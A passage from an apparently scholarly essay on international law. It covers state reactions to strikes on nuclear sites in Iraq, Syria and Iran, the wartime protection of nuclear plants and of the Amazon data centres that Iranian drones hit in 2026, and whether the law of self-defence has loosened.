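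| Iran, 22 June 2025 (United States) | In non-compliance | No condemnation | No condemnation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Iran, from 28 February 2026 (Israel and the United States) | In non-compliance | Condemned only Iran's attacks on its neighbours | No condemnation | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

An attack on a state that has not been found in breach of safeguards does not always draw condemnation. The Board had found neither Iraq nor Iran in breach when their sites were bombed in 1980, in the raids on Bushehr or in January 1991, yet neither the Security Council nor the IAEA condemned those attacks, all of which took place during wars. The Board had not found Ukraine in breach either, and it did deplore Russia's actions, but it was also objecting to the invasion.

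Without the wartime raids, four cases remain: Osirak, al-Kibar and the attacks that opened the wars of 2025 and 2026. The hypothesis fits all four, since the Council condemned only the strike on Iraq, the one state with a clean record. But the position of the United States fits the reactions equally well. It voted to condemn the Osirak raid, did not object to the one on al-Kibar, defended Israel's right to act in June 2025 and joined the attack in 2026. Israel's secrecy could also explain the reaction to al-Kibar, regardless of Syria's record.

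The four cases cannot separate the effect of safeguards breaches from the effects of other factors that changed with them, including a permanent member's support for the attacker. It would help to see how the Council reacted if a country without such support openly attacked a state in breach outside a war, or if a US ally, with US support, attacked a fully compliant state. Neither has happened. The factors may also be linked, because Iran's breaches probably made it easier for the United States to support Israel.

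The Non-Aligned Movement condemned the al-Kibar strike both before and after the Board found Syria in breach of safeguards. Its statements in 2009 and 2012 used almost the same words, so the finding seems to have made no difference, at least to that group.

### How governments used Iran's record

The positions of individual governments provide more evidence than the Council's decisions do. Eight states sat on both the IAEA Board and the Security Council in June 2025. Britain, France, South Korea and the United States voted for the finding against Iran, and none of them condemned Israel the next day. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia abstained or voted against it, and all four condemned Israel, as the record of the UN Security Council's *9936th meeting* (2025) shows. The pattern held for all eight states, but a government's relations with Washington could explain both its vote on the Board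 and its statement in the Council.

Japan, which was on the Board but not the Council, is a more useful case. It voted for the finding, then criticised Israel more sharply than most American allies did. Its ambassador, Atsushi Kaifu, told the Board that the use of force during negotiations was "completely unacceptable" (*IAEA6月理事会(議題13 その他)ステートメント*). The foreign minister, Takeshi Iwaya, said that Japan "strongly condemns this action" (Arab News, *Japan ‘strongly condemns’ Israel’s attack on Iran*, 2025).

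Nine days after Israel's attack, the United States bombed the same programme. Iwaya said Japan "understands" that the strikes showed American determination to calm the situation and keep Iran from getting a bomb, Japan Today reported. Iran's safeguards record had not changed, so it cannot explain Japan's softer tone. The attacker was now Japan's main ally, and a war was under way. Reporters had earlier asked Iwaya why Japan joined the G7's statement supporting Israel's self-defence, and he had pointed to Iran's retaliation, according to Arab News.

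Other states also treated the two questions separately. Spain, Italy and Colombia voted for the finding in June 2025, and all three objected on legal grounds to the attack of February 2026.

Australia came closest to using Iran's breaches as an excuse for the strikes. On 23 June 2025 a journalist asked whether the government believed the American strikes were legal. In *Press conference*, Prime Minister Albanese (2025) replied that if Iran had complied with reasonable requests, "including by the IAEA, then circumstances would have been different". He avoided the question and did not say that Iran's breaches made the strikes lawful. After the 2026 attack, Albanese, Marles and Wong, in *Statement on Iran*, cited the Board's finding immediately before declaring their support for the United States. These statements are direct evidence that Iran's record mattered to one government, or at least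 was useful to it in public, but they are poor evidence of *opinio juris* because neither offered a legal argument.

In the Council on 13 June, France, Denmark, South Korea and Panama mentioned the finding, but none gave it as a reason for not condemning Israel. France called the Agency's assessment "technical and impartial" and separately affirmed Israel's right to protect itself. South Korea noted that this was the first such finding in 20 years, then warned that a military solution would only entrench instability. Panama said it could not yet draw firm conclusions from the breaches.

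Israel's critics disagreed about whether the finding was sound. Russia dismissed it as biased and insisted that Iran was "strictly complying" with its obligations, which suggests it thought a breach would weaken Iran's case with other governments. Pakistan did not discuss the finding. It objected that Israel had attacked sites under safeguards, and quoted Resolution 487 as if the Council's words about Osirak applied to Natanz.

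Pakistan's approach has some merit, because a state can be in non-compliance while a particular site remains under inspection. Iran's breaches mostly concerned old activities at places it had never declared, such as Turquzabad and Varamin. Israel bombed Natanz, a declared plant that inspectors were still visiting. A finding of non-compliance is therefore a weak reason to treat an attack on such a site as less serious.

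### Enforcement through the Security Council

The lawful response to a breach is for the Board to report it and the Council to decide what to do. Algeria made this point on 13 June, when it objected to the use of force without the Council's authorisation or a legitimate claim of self-defence. A report does not by itself bring new sanctions, as bne IntelliNews noted in September 2026. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, called that month's report a procedural step that the Statute required, and asked all parties to respect the UN Charter.

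The obvious objection is that going to the Security Council would achieve nothing, because Russia and China can veto any measure against Iran. Murphy thought concrete action unlikely for that reason. If the Council never acts, a state can break its safeguards agreement with little penalty, and its neighbours have to live with the result.

But the Council had already imposed sanctions on Iran in resolutions passed between 2006 and 2010. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, these took effect again on 28 September 2025 through a special procedure that Russia and China could not veto. Both countries dispute that the resolutions are back in force, and Britain rejected their position in a Council meeting, according to the UN transcript. On the Western view, Iran had been under renewed sanctions for five months when Israel and the United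 States attacked in February 2026.

When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, nobody had tried to enforce the new finding, because the Board had decided the day before to give Iran more time. By June 2026, Israel had attacked Iran twice without waiting for a referral to the Council. That month its foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, called a referral "necessary and long overdue", according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*.

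France warned in 1983 against making protection from attack depend on inspection, and the Board's voting rules add to that danger. Seventeen votes were enough to find Syria in non-compliance. If such a finding made it lawful to attack a country, a simple majority vote of the Board could remove a protection that, under the Charter, only an armed attack or a Security Council decision can set aside.

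## Protection of nuclear plants and data centres under the laws of war

The laws of war include one rule written for nuclear sites, Article 56 of the 1977 treaty Additional Protocol I. It covers the power station at Bushehr but not the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and Iran, Israel and the United States have never joined the treaty. More general rules therefore govern most cases. They also governed Iran's drone strikes of 1 March 2026 on Amazon data centres in the Gulf.

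### What Article 56 protects

The treaty text published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs protects "dams, dykes and nuclear electrical generating stations". Nobody may attack them if the attack could release dangerous forces, such as floodwater or radioactive material, and cause "severe losses among the civilian population". The ban applies even when the installation is a military objective. It also covers other military objectives at or near the installation, such as troops camped beside a reactor, if attacking them could have the same effects.

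Zeith and Giorgou (2022), in *Dangerous forces*, explain how strict this ban is. They are legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. Because the treaty refers to an attack that "may" cause a release of radiation, an attacker has to be able to rule one out. Deaths from radiation illness count as civilian losses even if they come years later. Unlike the proportionality rule, the ban does not weigh civilian losses against military advantage, so an attack that is dangerous enough is illegal however useful it would be.

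A nuclear power station loses this protection only if it supplies electricity in "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and an attack is the only feasible way to stop that. Zeith and Giorgou read the exception narrowly and do not count feeding a national grid that the army also uses, or powering an arms factory, as direct support. Even where the support is direct, an attacker may be able to end it by cutting power lines instead. Janakan Muthukumar, a doctoral researcher in Canada, worries in *From Iran to Zaporizhzhia* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that governments will stretch the exception, and wants them to prove that it applies to each site.

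Enrichment plants, like research reactors, fall outside Article 56. The list of protected installations follows the word "namely", which suggests that it is complete, and neither Natanz nor Fordow generates electricity. The Lieber Institute's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* also takes the wording to exclude nuclear sites that produce no power. The ICRC recommends extending the rule to chemical plants and oil refineries, which would be unnecessary if the list gave only examples. An unfinished power station such as Darkhovin is closer to the type the article names, but until it has fuel it has no radioactive material to release.

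The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* records which states have joined.

| State | Position on Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|
| Iran, United States | Signed in 1977, never ratified |
| Israel | Neither signed nor joined |
| Syria, United Arab Emirates | Joined in 1983 |
| Bahrain | Joined in 1986 |
| Russia | Ratified in 1989 |
| Ukraine | Ratified in 1990 |
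| Iraq | Joined in 2010 |

In every strike on a nuclear site in Iraq, Syria or Iran, the attacker, the target or both were not party to Additional Protocol I at the time, so its Article 56 did not bind them. Article 56 does bind Russia and Ukraine at Zaporizhzhia. A weaker customary rule applies to everyone else. According to Zeith and Giorgou, it requires attackers and defenders at least to take "particular care" to avoid a release when fighting at or near such an installation.

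### Natanz, Fordow and Bushehr under the general rules

The definition of a military objective is customary law and binds every state, as Just Security's *Civilian infrastructure becomes lawful target* notes. An object's contribution to military action can come from its nature, location, use or purpose, and the advantage of destroying it must be definite in the circumstances at the time. "Use" means what the object does now, and "purpose" means what its owner intends to do with it later.

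Iran had not made a weapon from the uranium it enriched at Natanz and Fordow, so the case for attacking them depends mainly on purpose. Lawyers disagree about how much proof this requires. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* describes a very broad reading, under which a bridge becomes a target when war begins because troops might cross it. Michael Schmitt asks for a "reasonable likelihood" of military use, while the test in the ICRC's commentary on the treaty is actual intent. Civilian use normally requires uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and Iran had a large stock at 60 per cent, so the plants probably met Schmitt's test in June 2025. They would have been less likely to meet the intent test, since American intelligence agencies thought Iran had not decided to build a bomb.

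Destroying the plants also had to bring a definite military advantage. A bomb that was at least a year away could not have affected the fighting that June. But the US Defense Department's manual on the laws of war accepts an advantage that is not immediate, provided it is not speculative, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt. The argument for such an advantage was weaker in February 2026, when the US secretary of state had just acknowledged that Iran was not enriching uranium. By then an attacker needed evidence that Iran meant to bring damaged plants back into use for weapons.

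Proportionality was probably easier to satisfy at the enrichment plants than it would be at a working reactor, because enrichment plants do not hold the intensely radioactive waste that builds up in a reactor. Muthukumar ranks operating power stations and some spent fuel pools as the most dangerous facilities, with research reactors usually well below them. But an attacker has to estimate the harm beforehand, so the lack of any reported release outside Iran's sites does not prove that the estimate was sound. Muthukumar wants states to record their assessment before they strike, including how material might escape and what alternatives they considered.

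The rules on precautions require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. The attacker must also call off an attack that turns out to be disproportionate, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, it must choose the one least dangerous to civilians. At a nuclear site, Muthukumar would prefer temporary or reversible measures to bombing where they achieve the same military result.

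Article 55 of the protocol protects the natural environment against "widespread, long-term and severe damage". Damage must meet all three conditions, so contamination confined to the grounds of Natanz would probably not qualify, while a reactor disaster at Bushehr might. Like Article 56, Article 55 does not bind Iran, Israel or the United States as a treaty rule, but Zeith and Giorgou argue that customary law also protects the environment.

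Bushehr is the only one of the three sites that Article 56 was written for. It is Iran's only working nuclear power plant, and its 915-megawatt reactor began operating in 2013, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities*. *Two distinct reasons striking Iran’s power plants is lawful* (2026), an essay on a Duke University site, argues that power stations can be military objectives because modern armed forces typically need electricity from the civilian grid. That would not be enough to remove a nuclear station's protection under Article 56, at least on the ICRC advisers' reading.

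Under the general rules, an attacker could rely on the grid argument but would still have to justify the risk of contamination. Zeith and Giorgou find it hard to imagine a proportionate attack that spread radioactive material unpredictably. The general rules therefore protect the reactor almost as well as Article 56 would. They give less protection to nearby targets, because Article 56 would also forbid a dangerous attack on those, however valuable they were.

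The danger at Bushehr in 2026 came from strikes near the reactor. A strike in March hit 350 metres from the reactor, but the IAEA reported no damage to it or injuries to staff (World Nuclear News, *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*). Iran told the IAEA that a fragment killed a member of the plant's protection staff on 4 April, in the fourth such incident in a few weeks (UN Geneva, *UN nuclear agency chief ‘deeply concerned’ by reports of latest attack* (2026)). Radiation levels did not rise.

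It is hard to say whether the attackers broke the law if we don't know what they were aiming at. But four strikes that close to a running reactor are difficult to reconcile with a duty of particular care, unless the targets were important and could not be attacked more safely.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

A data centre is a building full of networked computers. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out the use of such computers to businesses, governments and universities, for ordinary websites as well as AI. On 1 March 2026, the day after the American and Israeli attack on Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. *Clouds of war* (2026), published by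 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

AWS divides each region into at least three separate zones so that the others can take over if one fails. The Free Press Journal's *Iran Hits Amazon Web Services Building in Bahrain* reports that the strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones and knocked out or degraded more than 109 services, and calls the outage one of the worst in AWS history. Chan describes the disruption as localised and limited because it did not spread globally, as some software failures have. It was still serious within the region, and people in the UAE had trouble using banking apps. SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Beirut, lists the taxi and delivery platform Careem and the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay among the businesses affected.

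More drone attacks disrupted AWS's Bahrain service later that month (Arab News, 2026, *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*). In September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, though most customers had re-established their operations elsewhere by then (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

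Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. But the Iranian news agency Fars said the Bahrain strike was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in the military and intelligence work of Iran's enemies, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

Sources disagree on whether Iran hit the Bahrain site directly. Fars said Iran had targeted it, but Amazon said a drone had struck "in close proximity", according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. UNIDIR counts all three sites as targets, while Klonowska and Schmitt leave the question open. If Iran aimed at the data centre and missed, lawyers would judge the strike as an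 attack on it. If Iran was aiming at something else, they would treat the damage to the data centre as incidental and ask whether it was excessive.

American and Israeli forces also bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026), an article on the blog Opinio Juris. SMEX says one of them reportedly had links to the Revolutionary Guards. If the Guards were using it for military work, that attack would be easier to justify than Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf.

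### Were the data centres military objectives?

Iran has not ratified the protocol, so customary law applied to its strikes. The Security Council found that Iran's attacks on its Gulf neighbours were illegal, but that finding does not settle whether its forces chose lawful targets.

A data centre becomes a military objective if armed forces use that particular building, or intend to, in a way that helps them fight. Klonowska and Schmitt stress that a contract between its owner and an army is not enough. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and hosts Maven, an AI system that American forces use in choosing targets. But there is no public evidence that American forces used the three damaged sites. The Pentagon normally requires cloud companies to keep its data inside the United States or on Pentagon premises. Klonowska and Schmitt think any military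 use was more likely to involve running AI, because moving the computing closer to the fighting reduces delays. A building where a military AI model was once trained would not be a military objective if it had no further military role.

Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Iran: Unlawful Strikes Across Gulf Endanger Civilians*, similarly rejected the claim that US ownership or connections can make a company's premises a lawful target. Media linked to the Revolutionary Guards had made that claim about a list of American firms. The report covers Iranian attacks on hotels, airports and Dubai's financial district and does not discuss data centres, but its reasoning applies equally to Amazon.

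#### Work that can move elsewhere

Even if American forces were using a data centre, destroying it may achieve little if the work moves to another one. Klonowska and Schmitt argue that the attacker would still gain a definite advantage, but that a smaller advantage would justify less civilian harm. UNIDIR holds that the assessment of advantage "must be independent of the existence of redundancy measures". That is hard to reconcile with the treaty, which requires a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Working backups are one of those circumstances, so Klonowska and Schmitt have the better argument. If the military work could continue elsewhere without interruption, it is doubtful that destroying the data centre would offer a definite advantage at all.

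Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that losing one data centre would matter little to Amazon, but that losing several in a zone could leave the backups without enough capacity for all the work. An attacker therefore gains more by hitting several sites at once, but also does much more harm to civilians.

A data centre is a lawful target only if attacking it brings a military advantage. RUSI suggests that Iran may have wanted to frighten foreign investors out of the Gulf, send a message to supporters of the American military and make ordinary people feel the effects of the war. None of these aims meets that test, because achieving them would not weaken the enemy's forces or strengthen Iran's.

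#### Doubt about how a site is used

An attacker in doubt about a normally civilian building must presume that it is civilian. It must also check before it attacks, so bombing a data centre to find out what it does is plainly unlawful. Fars may have misreported Iran's reason for attacking. Klonowska and Schmitt think it more likely that Iran attacked because its enemies might have been using the sites, but that would not be enough either. In their view, an attacker does not need complete certainty, but it must have enough information for its decision to be reasonable.

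RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using these data centres. Cloud companies do not publish who their clients are or where each client's work runs, and the work can move between sites. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, sees this secrecy as the main difficulty. Shared data centres cannot all be given the same status, because some do run military work and treating them all as military would abolish the presumption of civilian status.

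The analyses differ in their conclusions about the Iranian strikes. Moffet and Travers call them likely war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt say they were illegal if the sites had no current or planned military use, but that too little information is public for a final verdict. UNIDIR gives no verdict. On the available evidence, the strikes were probably unlawful, because Iran has given no sign that it knew of any military work at the sites. Later evidence of such work would not show that Iran had made the checks the law required. A war crime is harder to establish because it also requires criminal intent, which Human Rights Watch describes as acting deliberately or recklessly.

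#### Buildings that soldiers and civilians share

Suppose Iran had known that American forces were using one floor of a data centre and that banks and hospitals were using the rest. Most lawyers would treat the whole building as a military objective, but they disagree about whether the attacker must count damage to the civilian servers when it weighs the harm. The United States and Israel would not count it if the attacker could not hit one part of the building without damaging the rest. The ICRC would count it, and would expect the attacker to spare the civilian servers if it could, perhaps by disabling the military ones with a cyberattack.

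Moffet and Travers go further, arguing that shared use may make any physical attack indiscriminate, because a bomb cannot pick out particular servers. They rely on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a later edition of the guide to cyber warfare, which condemns attacking a mostly civilian data centre when a more precise cyberattack would do. But an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not, or cannot, direct it at a specific military objective. If the building as a whole is the objective, a drone can be directed at it. The harm to civilian users must then be judged under the rule of proportionality, and could still make the attack illegal.

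#### Harm to banks, hospitals and other services

An attacker must consider the harm it can foresee outside the building as well as the damage inside. Klonowska and Schmitt would count a death caused by a hospital losing a vital service, but not the inconvenience of losing access to a bank account, unless that led to a physical effect such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of a digital service can count as harm on its own.

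They also disagree about whether data is an "object". If it is, an attacker would have to weigh the damage to UAE customers whose only copies were in the lost zone. Otherwise, only the ruined machines and any physical consequences count. Much of what a modern city would lose in a large outage therefore counts for little under the rules. The secrecy of cloud computing reduces its weight further, because an attacker has to consider only foreseeable harm and may not know which hospitals depend on a site.

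### Proposals for special protection

SMEX argues that data centres should not be lawful targets. It also asks governments and companies to separate civilian and military work so that data centres "do not become lawful targets", and so concedes that they can under present law. Its proposal is therefore closer to a demand for this separation than for immunity from attack.

Article 56 is a poor basis for giving data centres immunity. It protects dams and nuclear power stations because breaking them open can kill people over a wide area. The ICRC's suggestion of adding chemical plants and refineries follows the same logic, since these also contain dangerous substances. A burning data centre can hurt people nearby, but it contains nothing comparable to a reservoir or a reactor core. The wider harm comes from losing its services, so a special rule for data centres would have to be based on that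 loss.

The protocol already has a rule of that kind in Article 54, which protects crops, livestock, drinking water installations and other things that civilians need to survive. Moffet and Travers suggest that it might cover data centres whose software manages such supplies. As written, the ban applies to attacks made "for the specific purpose of denying" civilians their sustenance, and nobody has shown that this was Iran's aim. But states could adopt a new rule on the same principle for data centres that water systems, hospitals or emergency services cannot do without. Most commercial data centres would probably not qualify, because people can survive without services such as food-delivery apps, and a centre is not indispensable if its work can move elsewhere in seconds.

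Any rule protecting data centres would have to deal with military use, because complete immunity would allow an army to run its targeting software from a protected building. An exception like the one in Article 56, for regular, significant and direct military support, would solve that problem in principle. But outsiders cannot see what a data centre is processing, so they could not check an attacker's claim that the exception applied or the owner's denial.

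For this reason, most of the proposals aim to keep military work out of civilian data centres. The laws of war already require states to take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians from attack. Moffet and Travers take this to mean that states must physically separate military and civilian data centres. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that separation would help, but stress that the duty covers only what is practicable. Where separation is not possible, they suggest keeping military work away from centres that hold health or banking data.

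South Korea has built a dedicated defence data centre, and Amazon sells the Pentagon portable, self-contained units. Elsewhere, armed forces increasingly share data centres with civilian users. Israel argues that commercial clouds give it storage and advanced chips that state-owned data centres could not provide. Buzatu expects governments to grow more dependent on companies, which can offer better computing sooner than governments can build it. Armed forces have another reason to resist separation, because an enemy could identify and attack a purely military data centre more easily.

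Buzatu proposes talks among states, companies and civil society on the model of the Montreux Document, a non-binding 2008 text on private military companies. UNIDIR looks to a new UN forum on information technology and security, and is working on voluntary guidelines for industry. Either process could clarify what separation requires and who should pay for it, though neither would ban attacks on data centres. States could then mark purely civilian sites, as Article 56 allows them to mark nuclear power stations with three orange circles, but an enemy would need some reason to believe the marking was accurate.

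## Whether the strikes have changed the law of self-defence

Of the four first strikes on nuclear sites since 1981 (Osirak, al-Kibar and the attacks that opened the two wars with Iran), the Security Council condemned only the one on Osirak. The law may have changed since then, or states may have become more willing to tolerate breaches of it.

### What it takes to change the rule

A new exception to the ban on force needs both state practice that fits it and a general belief that such practice is lawful (*opinio juris*). The Iranian legal scholar Siamak Karimi collects the tests in *Armed Attack on (Military) Nuclear Programs* (2026). In a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed, the International Court of Justice asked for practice that was "extensive and virtually uniform". The International Law Commission does not require every state to take part, but it looks for participants from different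 regions and with different interests. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court declined to find *opinio juris* on a matter that left states "profoundly divided".

The ban on force may be harder to change than most customary rules, because most lawyers class it as *jus cogens*. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a *jus cogens* rule can be modified only by a later rule of the same rank that the community of states as a whole accepts. Karimi concludes that the silence of some states could hardly ever be enough for such a change. But some scholars doubt that the ban has this rank, and a new reading of "armed attack" or "imminent" might count as interpretation rather than modification. A government that wants more freedom to use force therefore has a reason to stretch the meaning of an existing word instead of announcing a new exception.

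The attackers' conduct alone falls far short of general practice, because it comes from only two allied governments. Israel took part in all four attacks, and the United States took part in the two wars with Iran. Raids carried out during wars already under way don't add to this practice, because none of those attackers claimed a right to strike first.

Defenders of the strikes can argue that few states face a hostile government that is building a nuclear weapon, so there will always be little state practice. They can also argue that the International Court of Justice gives particular weight to the practice of states whose interests a rule specially affects. But a right to bomb nuclear programmes would also specially affect the states that might be bombed, and Iraq, Syria and Iran all called the attacks on them illegal. If the law has changed, it is because other governments accepted the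 Israeli and American strikes.

### The case that the law has loosened

Those who think the law has loosened can point out that condemnation has steadily weakened. All fifteen Council members condemned Israel in 1981. In 2007 the Council did not meet to discuss the strike on al-Kibar. In June 2025 its members disagreed openly, and in 2026 Canada and Australia supported the attack within hours, while the Council condemned only Iran's strikes on its neighbours. Karimi considers the strikes on Iran unlawful, but he accepts that states no longer reject such attacks as consistently as they once did, and that some states' silence over al-Kibar and Iran may indicate a shift.

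This view has a serious argument behind it. Deeks cites Sir Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer, who holds that a state can reasonably treat an attack with weapons of mass destruction as imminent earlier than a conventional one, because the danger is far greater and the state can do little to protect its people once the attack has begun. Governments may have come to agree with him as nuclear technology spread. Deeks raised this possibility after al-Kibar, cautioning that one case could not prove it, and there are now three cases.

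The weakening is much clearer among America's allies than among states in general. The Non-Aligned Movement condemned both the al-Kibar strike and the attack of June 2025. The decline has also not been steady if American strikes on other weapons sites count. *The Challenge to Jus ad Bellum* (Magi, 2022) describes the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant at al-Shifa in Sudan in August 1998. The United States said that al-Qaeda, which had just bombed two American embassies, was using the plant to make chemical weapons. The Arab League called the attack aggression, and Russia, China and Pakistan criticised it. Britain and Israel approved. When the Security Council met on Afghanistan later that month, no member mentioned the bombing in Sudan. The Council's silence as early as 1998 suggests that the attacker's identity matters at least as much as the date.

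A government can also react mildly without accepting a legal claim. Karimi groups Britain, France, Denmark, Greece, Panama and Somalia together because in June 2025 each either mentioned Israel's right of self-defence or stressed the danger of Iran's programme, but a state that thinks the programme dangerous may still think it unlawful to bomb it. Canada and Australia gave no legal ground for their support in 2026.

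### What the 2003 invasion of Iraq adds

The invasion of Iraq drew far more support than any strike on a nuclear site. Karimi counts at least 37 states that joined the United States, and calls the war the most significant precedent for a new exception. The circumstances also seemed to favour such an exception, because the United States had published its 2002 National Security Strategy six months earlier and it accused Iraq of having weapons of mass destruction.

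But the United States did not rely on that strategy when it had to justify the war. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 20 March 2003 from the Permanent Representative* (2003), its ambassador, John Negroponte, based the invasion on three Council resolutions:

- Resolution 678 of 1990 had authorised force against Iraq after it invaded Kuwait.
- Resolution 687 of 1991 had set the terms of the ceasefire, which included disarmament.
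- Resolution 1441 of 2002 had found Iraq in "material breach" of those terms and given it a final opportunity to comply.

Negroponte argued that Iraq's breach removed the basis for the ceasefire and revived the authority to use force. He added only near the end that the operations were "necessary steps to defend the United States", and he did not mention Article 51. Britain likewise cited Iraq's breach of the ceasefire conditions in a letter that the United Nations (2003) also circulated.

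Many governments disputed the argument. The Los Angeles Times reported at the time that some lawyers said the Council itself had to rule on a breach or specifically authorise the war. Magi finds that most states condemned the invasion, including Yemen, Libya, Iran, Lebanon and Syria, which arguably had more to fear from Iraqi weapons than the United States did. Iran and Lebanon also expressly rejected preventive self-defence. The governments that spoke in favour of the invasion, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, relied on the material breach.

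The 37 states therefore cannot count as supporters of preventive self-defence, since the coalition went to war on a different legal ground. Magi lists the United States and Australia as having invoked preventive self-defence, but her evidence is mostly speeches and strategy papers. The United States had published the doctrine in its strategy, yet its letter to the Council relied on a disputed reading of old resolutions. It may have wanted an argument its allies could share, which would suggest that they did not share the doctrine.

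| Case | Who acted | Main legal ground | Other states that accepted that ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime raids, 1980–91 | Iran, Iraq, US-led coalition | Existing war or Council authority; Iraq mostly denied its raids | No claim to strike first |
| Osirak, 1981 | Israel | A wide right of self-defence | None in the Council |
| al-Shifa, 1998 | United States | Self-defence after the embassy bombings | Britain and Israel approved the strike |
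| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | US-led coalition | Security Council resolutions | A minority of states |
| al-Kibar, 2007 | Israel | None given | No claim to accept |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel, then the United States | Imminent threat, existing war, defence of Israel | None clearly |
| Iran, February 2026 | Israel and the United States | Existing war, past Iranian attacks | None clearly, though several backed the attack |

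### Excuses that confirm the ban

The strongest reason to think the law has not changed comes from the Nicaragua case, in which Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting rebels and mining Nicaraguan ports. The International Court of Justice had to decide whether a customary ban on force could exist when states broke it so often.

In paragraph 186 of its 1986 judgment, the Court reasoned that a rule can be custom even if states do not follow it perfectly. It is enough that their conduct is generally consistent with the rule and that they generally treat departures as breaches rather than as signs of a new rule. The Court added that when a state appears to break the rule but defends itself by "appealing to exceptions or justifications contained within the rule itself", the effect is "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the excuse is sound. Similarly, a driver who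 tells the police that he was speeding to reach a hospital accepts that there is a speed limit, even if his excuse is false.

The Court said in paragraph 207 that the law could change if a state relied on "a novel right or an unprecedented exception" and other states shared its view in principle. It found that this had not happened. American officials had given political reasons for intervening, such as Nicaragua's ideology and level of armaments, but their legal argument was ordinary collective self-defence.

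The same reasoning fits most of the later strikes. In 2025 the United States invoked Article 51, and Israel's foreign ministry denied that it was acting in preventive self-defence. In 2026 both states said they were continuing an existing war. Israel came closest to claiming a new right in 1981, when Blum asked the Council to recognise a wider right of self-defence, but no member agreed.

Writing about the 2026 war in *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, published by Just Security, a group of American lawyers argue that breaking a rule can be a step towards changing it only if the state proposes a new rule that every state may use. They find no sign that Israel or the United States would let other governments attack whenever they felt threatened.

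Paragraph 186 explains why the ban survives, but it does not guarantee that the exceptions will stay as narrow as they are. If an attacker describes a danger several years away as "imminent" and other governments agree, more attacks become lawful even though the wording of the law stays the same. Chris Gevers, a South African international lawyer, warned in the Mail & Guardian that stretching imminence to cover speculative threats weakens the ban in practice.

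The Court's reasoning also depends on other states treating departures from a rule as breaches. They did so in 1981, but in 2025 and 2026 many Western governments would not say whether there had been a breach. This leaves the attackers' excuses unanswered, though it does not amount to accepting them. The claim of an existing war most needs an answer, because many states have an unresolved conflict that they could cite.

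### Breaches without penalty

Some writers think arguing over exceptions misses the larger change. Michael Glennon, an American law professor whom Magi cites, regards the rules on force as "paper rules" that express an aspiration but are not binding. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) applies a version of this view to the Iran war, arguing that an older idea of self-defence now operates in practice, while the Charter's version "survives only as vocabulary".

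Shany and Cohen, writing on Just Security, point to one possible older idea, the nineteenth-century right of self-preservation. Under it, a state's first duty was to survive, and it could strike preventively or intervene in a neighbour's affairs to do so. They think some states have implicitly returned to this doctrine because the Security Council failed to deal with threats to their existence. They consider this understandable but "highly problematic", since any government could abuse the right.

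There is good evidence that the ban now restrains powerful states less. Israel never paid Iraq the redress that the Council said Iraq was due, and neither Israel nor the United States has faced UN sanctions over any of these strikes. Several European ministers spoke in 2026 as if the law were optional. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said that international law "isn't the only framework". Belgium's defence minister, Theo Francken, left the question of legality to lawyers and called the attack absolutely justified, without denying that it might be illegal. This attitude is different from accepting a new exception to the ban, and perhaps more damaging.

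Unpunished breaches are not new, though. The United Nations High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, which advised the Secretary-General in 2004, wrote that members had broken the rules on force "literally hundreds of times" in the UN's first 44 years. The Court still found in its Nicaragua judgment, which dates from that period, that the ban on force was binding custom. A rule lapses through disuse only if states stop relying on it, and they have not. Rebecca Hamilton notes on Just Security that, in the same week as the February 2026 attack, Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia supported a General Assembly resolution backing Ukraine against Russia's invasion. Twelve days into the war, 135 states sponsored the resolution that condemned Iran for attacking its neighbours.

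Those votes show that the ban is still law, but that governments apply it selectively. The American lawyers who answered Shany and Cohen warn that international law will eventually stop functioning if states condemn only their adversaries and weaker countries. That has not yet happened. The more immediate effect is that a state with powerful friends can expect few consequences for breaking the rule, and the rule is unlikely to give much protection to states without such friends.

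### A looser reading of "imminent"

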